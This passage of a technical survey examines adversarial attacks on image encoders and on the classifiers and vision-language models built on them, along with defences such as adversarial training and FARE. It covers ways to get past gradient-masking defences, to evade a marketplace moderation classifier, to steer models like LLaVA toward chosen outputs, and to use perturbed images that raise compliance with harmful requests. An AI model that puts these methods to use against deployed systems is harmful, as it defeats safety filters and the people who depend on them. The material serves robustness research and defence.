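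An attacker can also change the small picture slightly instead of replacing all of it. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) notes that existing defences easily block plain scaling attacks, and it combines the weakness of the scaling step with an ordinary adversarial example. The attacker places the slight change on the pixels that the resizing algorithm reads. This again requires some knowledge of the model, but leaves much less to detect. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, report reliable detection of attacks that replace the whole small picture, even when the attacker knows the detector. They claim strong performance on attacks that alter only minor parts.

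### Steps that hide the gradient

Unlike resizing, rounding has no useful gradient. Suppose t rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 17, which leaves 16 levels between 0 and 255. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes its rounded value, so the derivative of t is zero nearly everywhere. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is then also zero, so PGD stays at its starting point, and a tester measures accuracy under attack almost as high as on clean images.

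The pipeline is no safer than before. A pixel at 120 rounds to 119, but raising it by 8 gives 128, which rounds to 136. With a budget of 8, an attacker can push every pixel to a neighbouring level unless its value is already an exact multiple of 17. A change of at most 8 in a pixel then becomes a change of 17 in the encoder's input. The attacker can't choose the direction for each pixel, but can still try a great many combinations.

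*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) showed how common this mistake was. It circumvented seven of the nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three ways a defence can spoil the gradient. A step may have no correct derivative, as with rounding. It may be random, so that the gradient changes between runs. Or it may run a network many times, feeding each output back in as the next input, which makes the gradient vanish or explode as it passes back through the long chain.

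For rounding, the tester can use the real step to compute the output but compute the gradient as if t returned its input unchanged. This technique, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), works because a rounded picture is close to the original, so a direction that raises the loss for one usually raises it for the other. For JPEG compression, the tester can use a closer approximation that smoothly imitates the actual compression steps.

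For a random step, such as a crop at a random position, a single gradient describes only one draw. The attacker should instead maximise the average loss,

E[L(g(f(t(x + δ))), y)],

where E is the average over the random choices in t. To estimate its gradient, the attacker draws t several times, computes a gradient for each draw, and averages them. More randomness makes the estimate noisier and the attack more expensive, but δ can still be harmful under most draws.

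Defenders repeatedly mistook the extra work of attacking a randomized defence for robustness. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Preprocessing Defenses* describes how a group of randomized defences passed weak evaluations and then failed under better ones. Later defences used a wider range of random transformations. One such defence, BaRT, lasted longer, but researchers broke it in 2022.

Purification is meant to remove the perturbation before the input reaches the classifier. DiffPure uses a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to turn noise into pictures by removing a little of it at a time. The purifier adds enough noise to the input to drown out a small perturbation, and the diffusion model then restores a clean picture. This should give some protection, because the model pulls the picture towards ones like those in its training data. However, the purifier is both random and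 very deep, so it can spoil the gradient in two of the textbook's three ways. A failed PGD attack on such a pipeline is weak evidence of robustness unless the tester has averaged over enough draws and computed the gradient correctly through all the denoising steps.

### What a query-only attacker gains from knowing t

Attackers who see only the final label have no access to gradients. They can instead use decision-based attacks, which search along the decision boundary by starting from a picture with the wrong label and moving it towards the original. Preprocessing interferes with this search because t maps many nearby pictures to the same output, so a query that differs from an earlier one only in discarded pixels yields no new information.

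In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) ran the HopSkipJump attack on an ImageNet classifier with and without knowledge of the preprocessor. They recorded the average size of the change to the original picture that caused an error, measured as Euclidean distance. A smaller distance means a stronger attack.

| Preprocessor | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows it |
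|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224, nearest-neighbour | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 4 bits (16 levels) | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Neural denoiser (SwinIR) | 24.4 | 10.5 |

If the system crops or resizes its inputs, the informed attacker first does the same to the picture, then runs the attack on the result. The system passes pictures of this size through unchanged, so every query tests the model directly. When the search ends, the attacker computes the smallest change to the original picture that will produce the picture found by the attack after cropping or resizing. For resizing, a matrix formula gives this change exactly.

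In the nearest-neighbour figures, the unaware attack's distance is 4.6 times the distance with no preprocessor, and 1,024 / 224 is also 4.6. This would be expected if the unaware attacker spreads a change of the usual strength over the whole large picture, including pixels that t discards. Per pixel value, both distances come to about 2.4 on the scale from 0 to 255. The two attacks might therefore differ little under a limit on the largest change to any pixel, despite the large difference in Euclidean distance.

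The rounding and JPEG results are more surprising, because an attacker who knows about the preprocessing needs a smaller change than with no preprocessor. Rounding probably explains this in part. A slight change can move a pixel value near a threshold by a full level, and an attacker who knows the levels can look for such pixels.

Knowing t doesn't always restore the attack to full strength. Against the neural denoiser, the informed attacker still needed almost three times the distance. Longer chains also helped the defender. A different attack, which sought a particular wrong label, needed a distance of 19 on the bare classifier. With resizing, cropping and JPEG compression in sequence, it needed 154 when informed and 283 when unaware, though part of the increase over the bare classifier comes from the larger original picture.

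Sitawarin and colleagues identify the preprocessor by guessing and checking. The attacker first finds two pictures that differ by one brightness step in one pixel but get different labels. Such a pair is so close to the decision boundary that almost any further change gives both pictures the same label. The attacker then guesses a preprocessor and alters the two pictures in ways that it would erase. If the guess is right, the labels can't change; otherwise, at least one probably will.

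In tests on models hosted by Hugging Face, a public model repository, it took an average of 52 queries to identify an unknown crop, 70 to identify a JPEG setting and 49 to identify a resizing method from a list of common ones. Without such a list, identifying the resizing method took 632 queries. At twenty uploads a day, the marketplace's seller would identify a common resizing method in three days. The decision-based attack itself is far slower, as the distance kept shrinking until about 10,000 queries. A seller who has downloaded the encoder may not need to guess the preprocessing, because most models on Hugging Face come with a description of it.

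Sitawarin and colleagues also cite findings that adding a little random noise to each input impedes all the decision-based attacks then in use. They describe preprocessing defences as largely ineffective against attackers with full knowledge of the model. A defence can therefore work against attackers who have only query access but fail against one who has the model f itself.

### Feature vectors without a program

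Another reason a malware detector with hand-built features is harder to attack through the gradient is that the attacker can easily compute a harmful h but then has to find a program that produces it. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury et al., 2019) calls this the inverse feature-mapping problem. A procedure that checks whether a program requests a certain permission has neither an inverse nor a derivative. An image encoder can't be inverted either, but it has a derivative, so the attacker can follow the gradient back to the pixels.

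Their paper distinguishes feature-space attacks, which change h, from problem-space attacks, which change the object itself. A feature-space attack thus resembles the direct objective, with the same risk of producing a representation that no input reaches. A problem-space attack has to satisfy four constraints:

- The attacker must have the means to make the change automatically. Adding code, for instance, is usually safer than removing it.
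- The program must still do what the attacker wants, which in practice means that it passes a set of tests.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- It must survive preprocessing, such as a tool that deletes code that never runs.

Satisfying these constraints has side effects. Suppose a linear detector flags any program with a positive score, and a malicious program scores 1. Adding a feature with weight −1.5 would lower the score to −0.5, so the attack succeeds in feature space. But if working code with this feature also requires a permission with weight 0.7 and a library with weight 0.2, the real program scores 0.4 and the detector still catches it. If their weights were negative, the extra features would help the attacker instead. These features depend on what the software needs to work, so they needn't change the program in the direction of the gradient, and the attacker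 usually can't calculate them in advance.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove two conditions that relate attacks on feature vectors to attacks using real programs. If no permitted feature vector evades the detector, no real program does, provided that the permitted vectors include everything real programs can produce. A feature-space test is therefore useful to the defender. Conversely, if a permitted feature vector evades the detector, a real program can too, but only if the attacker has a valid transformation for every permitted change in the features. Images nearly meet this requirement because an attacker can set each pixel independently, but software generally doesn't.

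The attacker therefore has to search for a modification that works. One approach tries random modifications and keeps those that lower the detector's score. Another uses the gradient to decide which features to add, then looks for code that contains them. "Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" presents an attack that inserts code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones. On a dataset of 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, it evaded the linear detector DREBIN and a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly, so that an attacker has to change more features. Producing one evasive app took a few minutes on average. The inverse problem slows the attack but did not prevent it in this case.

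### Training on changes that could not happen

A few minutes per program is practical for an attacker but slow for a defender who wants thousands of examples to train on. Feature-space examples take much less time to generate. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi et al., 2022) reports that PGD took 0.002 seconds per malware example, while AIMED, an attack that modifies real Windows programs and checks that they still work, took 45.3 seconds. At those rates, generating 1,500 examples takes 3 seconds with PGD and about 19 hours with AIMED.

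They trained detectors on each kind of example and tested them against realistic attacks in three domains. For text, the realistic attack, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms, and the unrealistic one misspells them. For botnet traffic (the messages that hijacked computers send), the realistic attack, FENCE, keeps related features consistent, such as the numbers of packets and bytes. The table gives the percentage of realistic attack examples that each model classified correctly.

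| Task | No hardening | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |
| Film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| News topics | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Botnet traffic, Neris | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |

Training on unrealistic examples barely helped malware detectors, helped text models somewhat, and worked as well as realistic training for botnet detectors. Quadrupling the number of unrealistic examples made no difference for malware, and quadrupling the misspelled examples never brought the text models up to the level of realistic training. Making the examples obey written rules about valid features did not help either. A second malware attack, MoEvA2, produced examples that satisfied all of these rules, but the detector trained on them scored 75.8%,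 slightly below the unhardened detector.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing how the attacks change examples. In the botnet data, the realistic and unrealistic changes pointed in nearly the same direction, with average cosine similarities between 0.88 and 0.97. On Neris, both attacks changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent through a particular port. For malware, the similarity was only 0.39. Direction can't fully explain the pattern, because misspellings and synonyms also had similarities of around 0.9, yet the protection was only partial. In the text data, the realistic examples spread over a wider area, so training on the unrealistic ones left parts of the decision boundary uncovered.

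The malware result is also confounded. AIMED moved its examples more than 2,000 times as far as PGD did, relative to the distance between a malicious program and the nearest harmless one. The detector was a random forest, a collection of decision trees with no gradient, so PGD had to compute its changes on a separate neural network. The failure may therefore be due as much to small changes computed on a different model as to the fact that no program could produce them. A defender can measure direction and distance before generating a full training set, but needs at least a few realistic examples for the comparison.

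## Attacking a known feature extractor without knowing the head

The marketplace's seller can compute the encoder's gradient but not the head's. The seller can train a substitute head on labelled examples, use an existing head trained for another task, or use no head and move the representation as far as possible from its original value.

### Class averages in place of the head

Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *Headless Horseman*, tried the stand-in on CIFAR-10. For each class k they averaged the representations of its training images to get a centroid μ_k. They then used the distance from an image's representation to each centroid where a normal attack would use the head's scores:

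d_k(x) = ‖f(x) − μ_k‖.

A large distance means the image is unlike class k, whereas a large ordinary score means the image is like class k. The attacker must therefore minimise the cross-entropy for the correct class instead of maximising it. The printed formula has a maximum, but the description of the experiments has a minimum, and only the minimum gives an attack. Each step moves h away from the centroid of its correct class and towards the others.

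It isn't surprising that centroids can do a head's job, because they nearly are one. Expanding the squared distance gives

−½‖h − μ_k‖² = μ_k·h − ½‖μ_k‖² − ½‖h‖².

The last term is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class scores highest. The nearest centroid is the class with the highest score under a linear head with rows W_k = μ_k and constants b_k = −½‖μ_k‖². Anyone with labelled examples of the right classes can compute this head without training anything.

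Abdelkader and colleagues compared the attack with PGD, which used a real head. They computed both attacks on one ResNet18, a common image network, and measured the accuracy of other ResNet18 networks trained from different random starting points.

| Budget | Accuracy after centroid attack | Accuracy after PGD with a head |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 85.13% | 85.75% |
| 2/255 | 66.87% | 67.41% |
| 4/255 | 37.64% | 35.24% |
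| 8/255 | 10.57% | 11.01% |

Having the head made almost no difference. This was also roughly true for victims with a different design, although those were single runs. But this attacker had the victim's labelled training data, and the head only summarizes how those labels relate to h. The experiment therefore shows that a head adds little for an attacker who already knows the task. The seller doesn't have the marketplace's labelled photographs, and an attacker who wants to disrupt every system built on an encoder may not know the tasks.

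### A head borrowed from another task

Abdelkader and colleagues call an attacker "label-blind" if they don't know the victim's classes or even how many there are. This attacker can use the public network's original head. In their test, that head sorted pictures into the classes of ImageNet, a large labelled photo collection. The attacker runs the victim's picture through the public classifier, ranks the ImageNet classes by score, picks one near the top and uses PGD to move the picture towards it. The picture need not belong to any ImageNet class. The method relies on the victim's head using some of the same features to tell its own classes apart. Classes further down the ranking made worse targets, probably because features that are hard to shift for one head are hard to shift for another.

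The victim was an ImageNet network with frozen lower layers and a new head for CIFAR-10. With a budget of 8/255 and 80 steps, the attack raised its error from 22.10% to 66.19%. Random Gaussian noise of the same magnitude raised it to 44.38%, about half the attack's increase. The paper's abstract reports the full drop in accuracy of "over 40%" without this comparison, so someone who reads only the abstract will credit the attack with about twice the effect it had beyond random noise. The network may have been so sensitive because the small CIFAR-10 images had to be enlarged to fit it.

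The paper is also inconsistent about which network it used. It describes the victim as a ResNet50 but the attack as using "the same pre-trained ResNet18 feature extractor", and the abstract also mentions ResNet18. The word "same" suggests that one of the names is a mistake. If so, the attacker had the victim's f. If the networks did differ, the attack had to transfer from one encoder to another, which would make the result more impressive.

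### Moving the representation without any head

The label-blind attack still needs some classifier, and many newer encoders come without one. The feature-level objective works without a classifier. Pulfer and colleagues use the version described earlier, which compares angles after subtracting the average representation.

Subtracting the average matters because many encoders produce representations far from the origin. Suppose the average is (10, 0) and two very different photographs give (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98, so they look almost identical. After subtraction they are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the similarity is −1. In practice the gain was small, and on four encoders subtraction lowered the accuracy remaining after the attack by 0.2 to 3 percentage points.

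The algorithm first computes the average over a set of training images and the centred representation of the attacked picture. It then runs 50 steps of PGD, with a budget of 8/255, to lower the similarity to that representation. As printed, the search starts from the unaltered picture, where the gradient is zero, so presumably rounding errors get it moving. Pulfer and colleagues save each result as an ordinary image file and reload it before measuring anything. They also fix the overall strength of the change at the equivalent of a root-mean-square shift of 2.55 on the scale from 0 to 255.

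Most of these encoders are vision transformers, which cut a picture into small square patches and compute a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch. Another token, the class token, summarises the whole picture. An attacker can target the class token, the patch tokens or both.

To compare this attack with one that uses the head, Pulfer and colleagues define relative efficiency as

η = 100 × (score after task-agnostic attack − clean score) / (score after task-specific attack − clean score).

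The measure η is 0 if the task-agnostic attack does nothing and 100 if it does as much damage as the attack built for the task. The main test used DINOv2, a public encoder trained without labels, with one head that classifies photographs and another that segments them by assigning a category to every pixel. The segmentation score measures how much the predicted and true regions overlap. The table gives the results for the smallest DINOv2 model, with η in brackets.

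| Attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Task-agnostic, class token | 7.9 (92%) | 19.2 (86%) |
| Task-agnostic, patch tokens | 0.1 (100%) | 11.6 (97%) |
| Task-agnostic, both | 2.0 (98%) | 13.3 (94%) |
| Built for classification | 0.0 (100%) | 19.8 (85%) |
| Built for segmentation | 40.6 (58%) | 9.2 (100%) |

For the patch-token attack on segmentation, the calculation is (11.6 − 81.4) / (9.2 − 81.4), or 97%.

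Random damage is a less likely explanation here than in the CIFAR-10 test, because the same model kept 95.8% accuracy after heavy JPEG compression and 94.5% after heavy blurring. However, Pulfer and colleagues don't list a test with random noise.

The damage also extended to quite different tasks. The smallest DINOv2 model's precision at finding pictures of the same building fell from 82.1% to 0.6% on easy queries, and the largest model's fell from 85.2% to 7.4%. CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions, can classify photographs by comparing them with class names. Its accuracy at this fell from 56% to 0.03%.

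### How much a task-specific attack gains

On the small model, the attack built for each task damaged that task more than any other attack did. The classification attack carried over to the other task better than the segmentation attack. It achieved 85% of the possible damage to segmentation, about as much as the task-agnostic attack on the class token, while the segmentation attack left the classifier right on 40.6% of photographs. Scoring explains part of this. In the examples Pulfer and colleagues print, the classification attack often left the outlines of objects intact and changed only their category, which the overlap score counts as completely wrong.

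On the next larger model, the patch-token attack reduced segmentation overlap to 7.5, while the attack built for segmentation reduced it to 8.9, so the patch-token attack had a relative efficiency of 102%. An attacker who knows the head can always ignore it, so an efficiency above 100% means that the segmentation attack wasn't the strongest possible one. Relative efficiency therefore compares two particular attacks and may understate how much knowing the head helps.

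Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, found a task where knowing the head helps the attacker considerably. Their task-agnostic attack disrupts both the representation and the attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others. On segmentation it did slightly better than a task-specific attack, reducing overlap to 0.8% compared with 1.0%. On depth estimation, which predicts how far away each pixel is, it did much worse. The small model's error was 0.49 on clean photographs, 2.60 after an attack built for depth and at most 1.50 after the task-agnostic one. Pulfer and colleagues' formula gives an efficiency of 48% for this model and 39% for the larger one.

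A likely reason is that a classifier's answer is either right or wrong, so any large shift that crosses a decision boundary makes it fully wrong. The error in a depth estimate can always grow, and an attacker who knows the head can keep increasing it. Silva and colleagues also found that damaging the representation worked better against classification, while damaging attention worked better against captioning, depth estimation and segmentation, which depend on how parts of an image relate to each other. An attacker who knows the task but not the head can use this finding to choose an objective.

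### Models that describe pictures

In a vision-language model, the encoder's tokens pass through a small projection into a language model, which writes a description or answers a question. Everything after the encoder acts as g and makes up most of the system. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) reports attacks on four such models, in which the encoder held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters.

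The untargeted attack pushes the encoder's output away from its original value. It starts by adding a tiny amount of noise to the picture, because the gradient is zero at the unmodified picture. The targeted attack pulls the output towards that of another picture, so that the model might describe a tank as an ambulance. The targeted test paired each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with another chosen at random. The table shows success rates at a budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

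| Model | Encoder's share of parameters | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 18% | 93.7% | 9.2% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 14% | 99.8% | 41.2% |
| FastVLM-7B | 1.6% | 99.8% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 10% | 93.0% | 2.0% |

Ignoring the language model also saves time. On Qwen2.5-VL, an attack through the encoder took about 100 seconds, while one through the whole model ran for over 20 minutes without success.

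The untargeted figures need some caution. A budget of 0.05 is 12.75 on the scale from 0 to 255, well above the usual 8, and the larger budgets in the paper are 25.5 and 51. Zini and colleagues call the changes imperceptible but report no test with viewers. They measured success by giving a small language model the descriptions of the original and altered pictures and asking whether the main idea, object or action differed. A photograph of a busy street has several fair one-sentence descriptions, and a little noise might switch the output from one to another. They don't report how often the judge finds a difference after adding random noise of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the 93% to 99.8% success rate is due to the attack.

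The targeted figures are more reliable. The judge could inflate them only by matching two unrelated descriptions, and the 2.0% for Phi suggests that it rarely did. A rate of 41% for random pairs can't be mostly judging error, unless the judge was far more lenient with Granite's descriptions than with Phi's.

*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for the untargeted result, using budgets of 2/255 and 4/255 and standard scores based on human answers. At 4/255, the average captioning score of three models on the COCO photo collection fell from 104.8 to 5.8. Accuracy on questions about text in pictures fell from 33.3% to 8.1%. Noise and a lenient judge are poor explanations for so much damage at such small budgets, so Zini and colleagues are probably right that untargeted attacks on the encoder nearly always work, even if their exact percentages are too high.

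Mei and colleagues also show that the strength of an attack depends heavily on which part of h it targets. Models like these usually read the patch tokens, not the class token. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, at 2/255, an attack on the class token left a captioning score of 43.6, while one on the patch tokens left 10.8. The choice of distance mattered just as much, since the patch-token attack left 46.9 when it used Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity. An attacker who knows only that the encoder is public could easily pick the weaker options and conclude that the system is robust.

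Against the same model, the strongest attack through the whole system reduced the captioning score to 3.1, compared with 7.1 for the encoder-only attack at 4/255. It reduced accuracy on questions about text to 0.0%, compared with 10.1%. Using the language model's gradient therefore still made the attack stronger, but took about five times the computing time.

The attacks generally harmed question answering less than captioning. On a broader set of questions, average accuracy fell from 66.2% to 36.3%. Mei and colleagues found that the models paid more attention to the prompt's words when answering questions than when writing captions. Some answers are also easy to guess. When Pulfer and colleagues attacked the encoder of another model, PaliGemma, accuracy fell from 95.9% to 76.0% on yes/no questions and from 76.9% to 41.6% on open questions.

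### Damaged features and correct answers

Mei and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect damage in h to get through. If the projection is a matrix A and the attack shifts the patch tokens by Δ, then

‖AΔ‖ ≥ σ_min(A) ‖Δ‖,

where σ_min(A), the smallest singular value, is the least by which A can stretch any vector. If it is above zero, no shift disappears in the projection. This guarantees that the language model receives altered input. It doesn't guarantee a different answer. The marketplace's head has no such bound at all, because only one direction among the 768 dimensions affects the margin, and a shift at right angles to it changes nothing.

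Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupted but Correct*, traced the damage from an attack through Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They tried to make the model caption 200 photographs "A coconut.", with a budget of 16/255. The first stage of the attack used only the encoder, and the second used the whole model, supplying the earlier words of the target caption at each step (teacher forcing). Despite the large budget and full access, only 38 photographs fell into the susceptible group, in which the attack worked on the encoder and the keyword appeared in freely written captions.

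The logit lens shows where the attack failed. It converts a model's internal state at any layer into a ranking of its whole vocabulary, as if that layer were the last. Just after the projection, "coconut" ranked higher than it did for the clean pictures, by 5,724 places out of 152,064 in the susceptible group and by 3,619 in a sample of 50 resistant photographs. By the last layer, "coconut" was still 3,754 places higher in the susceptible group but 1,580 places lower in the resistant sample. The reversal began around the middle of the language model.

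Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the attack affects the encoder about equally in all cases and that the language model determines the outcome, amplifying the damage in some pictures and suppressing it in others. Their numbers support suppression better than they support equal damage or amplification. The susceptible group's gain shrank from 5,724 places to 3,754, which does not look like amplification. That gain was also larger than the resistant group's from the start, as expected, because they classed a photograph as resistant when the encoder-only stage failed to reach its target. The evidence is correlational and covers one model and one caption.

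They also report that, once the caption had begun with "A", the rank of "coconut" was exactly 3,488 for every photograph, clean or attacked, and they take this as a fixed limit of the model. A rank that is the same for 200 different photographs may not depend on the photograph, in which case it is not evidence about the attack.

The study makes it hard to believe that a damaged representation always leads to the output the attacker wants. It's much less informative about untargeted attacks, because it groups captions by whether they contain the word "coconut", and a caption can be wrong without it. That fits the gap between 93.7% and 9.2% that Zini and colleagues found on a smaller model of the same family.

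### One encoder in many systems

An attacker who alters a picture to disrupt a public encoder can disrupt every system built on that encoder without repeating the work. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, reduced the work further with a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on any picture. They trained a network to produce a pattern that moves representations far from their original positions. The pattern also alters fine texture as much as possible, because they had found that a large shift in the representation may only move a picture within its own class.

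They tested 14 public encoders, each trained once on CIFAR-10 and once on ImageNet, with four classification tasks. Their threat model gives the attacker neither the encoder's training data nor the victim's, but many of the tests were easier for the attacker than that. They made the patterns from CIFAR-10 or ImageNet pictures, and two of the four tasks also used those collections. In five of the eight settings behind each average, the attacker therefore had pictures from the encoder's training collection, the victim's, or both. On average, a pattern limited to 10/255 succeeded 61% to 88% of the time, depending on the encoder, and a visible patch covering 3% of the picture succeeded 78% to 95% of the time. On ten-class tasks the patch's success rate was often close to 90%, as expected if it made the classifier give every picture the same label. This kind of attack is more worrying for a marketplace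 than one altered photograph, because sellers could pass the pattern around without needing to understand it.

The risk is smaller if customers change the encoder. Pulfer and colleagues computed attacks on the public versions of three encoders and tried them on copies further trained on ImageNet. The table shows the remaining accuracy on ten ImageNet classes.

| Encoder | Unchanged | Fine-tuned with LoRA | Fully fine-tuned |
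|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights in place, hardly helped, while full fine-tuning nearly removed the problem. However, Zhou and colleagues report that their universal patterns still worked very well after full fine-tuning. They describe fine-tuning on a small amount of data, which may have left the encoder closer to the original, and they allowed a larger change to each pixel. Neither group varied the amount of fine-tuning to see when protection begins, and until someone does, a company shouldn't assume that its fine-tuning was enough.

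Attackers also benefit from knowing which encoder a system uses. Pulfer and colleagues found that attacks of normal strength seldom worked on an encoder other than the one they were computed on. Even with changes about two and a half times as large, a basic attack computed on another encoder left DINOv2 with 85.5% accuracy, though a more elaborate method reduced this to 39.2%. A wrong guess about the encoder therefore makes an attack harder but not impossible. In some tests by Mei and colleagues, attacks transferred better when computed on an adversarially trained encoder.

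Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that their altered pictures don't withstand resizing or flipping. Systems that share an encoder may preprocess pictures differently, so an attack prepared for one system may be much less effective on another.

### What a secret head protects

Keeping the head secret offers little protection against an attacker who will accept any wrong answer from a system with many possible answers. Most directions out of the correct region lead to some wrong class, and the attacks above found such directions without knowing the classes.

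The marketplace has only two classes, and the seller needs the item to be classified as "permitted". The main experiments all had more classes or free text, so they don't show how well pushing h away from its starting point would work here. Pushing h away might move a prohibited item further into the prohibited region. Abdelkader and colleagues mention an earlier study of a similar attack with two classes, which did not demonstrate success.

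The seller would do better with centroids. They can collect photographs of permitted goods from the marketplace and take their own of prohibited ones. The difference between the two groups' average feature vectors is an estimate of the direction that the secret head uses. If the estimated and true directions have a cosine similarity of 0.7, shifting h along the estimate changes the margin 70% as much as an equally long shift along the true direction. Keeping W and b secret doesn't prevent this, because the head has to be consistent with the goods that the marketplace openly sells.

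Keeping the head secret protects the system more when the attacker needs a precise result, such as a depth estimate that is wrong by a large amount. The low success rates of targeted attacks on vision-language models suggest this, but the language models in those tests were public and the attackers mostly ignored them. The results show that it is hard to steer a language model through its encoder alone, but not that hiding the language model would stop an attacker who could otherwise have used its gradient.

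A secret head also prevents the seller from testing altered photographs before uploading them. A seller who had both the feature extractor and the head could try thousands and upload only one that works. Without the head, the seller can test only by uploading, at most twenty photographs a day, and the marketplace records every failure. The seller also learns something about the head from each answer, so this protection lasts only as long as the marketplace limits uploads and someone reviews the rejected photographs.

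## Making the extractor robust and training a head on it

A marketplace that builds on a public encoder can't stop sellers from computing the encoder's gradient, but it can choose an encoder whose output barely changes when the input changes slightly. Training such an encoder is expensive, so most companies would download one and add their own head. Their protection then depends on how much of the encoder's robustness remains after that step.

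### Training with labels and without

Adversarial training, the usual way to make a network robust, runs an attack inside the training loop. For each batch of images, the developer uses a few steps of PGD to find harmful changes, then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images:

minimise the average of max L(g(f(x + δ)), y) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

This requires labels and a head. With CLIP, captions such as "A photo of a dog" can supply the head, because the text encoder turns each caption into a vector whose cosine similarity to h serves as the score for that class. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no training on labelled examples of the classes. TeCoA, the first method for making CLIP robust, adversarially trains only the image encoder on ImageNet, with captions for the 1,000 classes as a fixed head.

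Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, describe two weaknesses of this approach. Training takes account only of the ImageNet captions, so it can distort h in ways that matter for other classes. It also ignores the length of h, because cosine similarity does, although a language model connected to the encoder reads the length too. Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor a head:

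minimise the average of max ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖² over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where f₀ is the original encoder. The inner maximisation is almost the feature-level attack, but it measures distance from the original encoder's output.

Suppose the largest such distance for an image x is r. The unaltered image is one of the allowed inputs, so f(x) is also within r of f₀(x), and a head built for the old encoder receives nearly the same inputs as before. By the triangle inequality, no allowed change can shift h by more than 2r. This limits the quantity that the two theorems of Nern and colleagues depend on, whatever head is added later. FARE needed only two passes over ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

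Changing the training data instead of the training method would take even less computation. Earlier work rebuilt images to contain only the features used by an adversarially trained network, and reported that ordinary training on them produced robust classifiers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, trained encoders on such images with three methods that need no labels. The encoders were largely non-robust under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks.

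### The cost on ordinary images

Schlarmann and colleagues tested each encoder on ImageNet and 13 other image collections. The table shows accuracy in percent, with accuracy under attack averaged over the 13 other collections.

| Encoder | Clean, ImageNet | Clean, 13 others | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.2 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
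| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.2 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 75.2 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.4 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

On the other collections, making the extractor robust lowered average clean accuracy by 6 to 19 points, but the drop varied widely between collections. With FARE at 4/255, accuracy fell from 77.9% to 63.8% on car models and from 62.6% to 18.3% on satellite images.

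FARE's small lead over TeCoA in the last column comes entirely from PCAM, a two-class medical task. The FARE encoder scored 50.0% there on clean images and 50.2% under attack, which is what a model would score if it gave nearly every picture the same answer, making it robust but useless. Without PCAM, the averages are 31.0% and 30.9%, so FARE's advantage at this budget is its clean accuracy.

The FARE encoder can also replace the original encoder in the vision-language model LLaVA without retraining the rest of the model. When Schlarmann and colleagues made this swap, the average score on four captioning and question-answering tasks fell from 76.2 to 65.0 on clean pictures but rose from 1.0 to 26.3 under attack at 4/255. They also tried to make LLaVA produce six chosen sentences, such as advice to sell stocks, using 25 pictures for each sentence. All 150 attempts worked with the original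 encoder, and none worked with FARE trained at 4/255.

Replacing the encoder only helps against attacks made through the image. With the original encoder, an attack at 16/255 raised the number of harmful requests that LLaVA complied with from 12 to 24 out of 40. With FARE, the number rose from 13 to 15. LLaVA complied with those 13 requests without any attack, and a better encoder won't change that.

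### Successors to FARE

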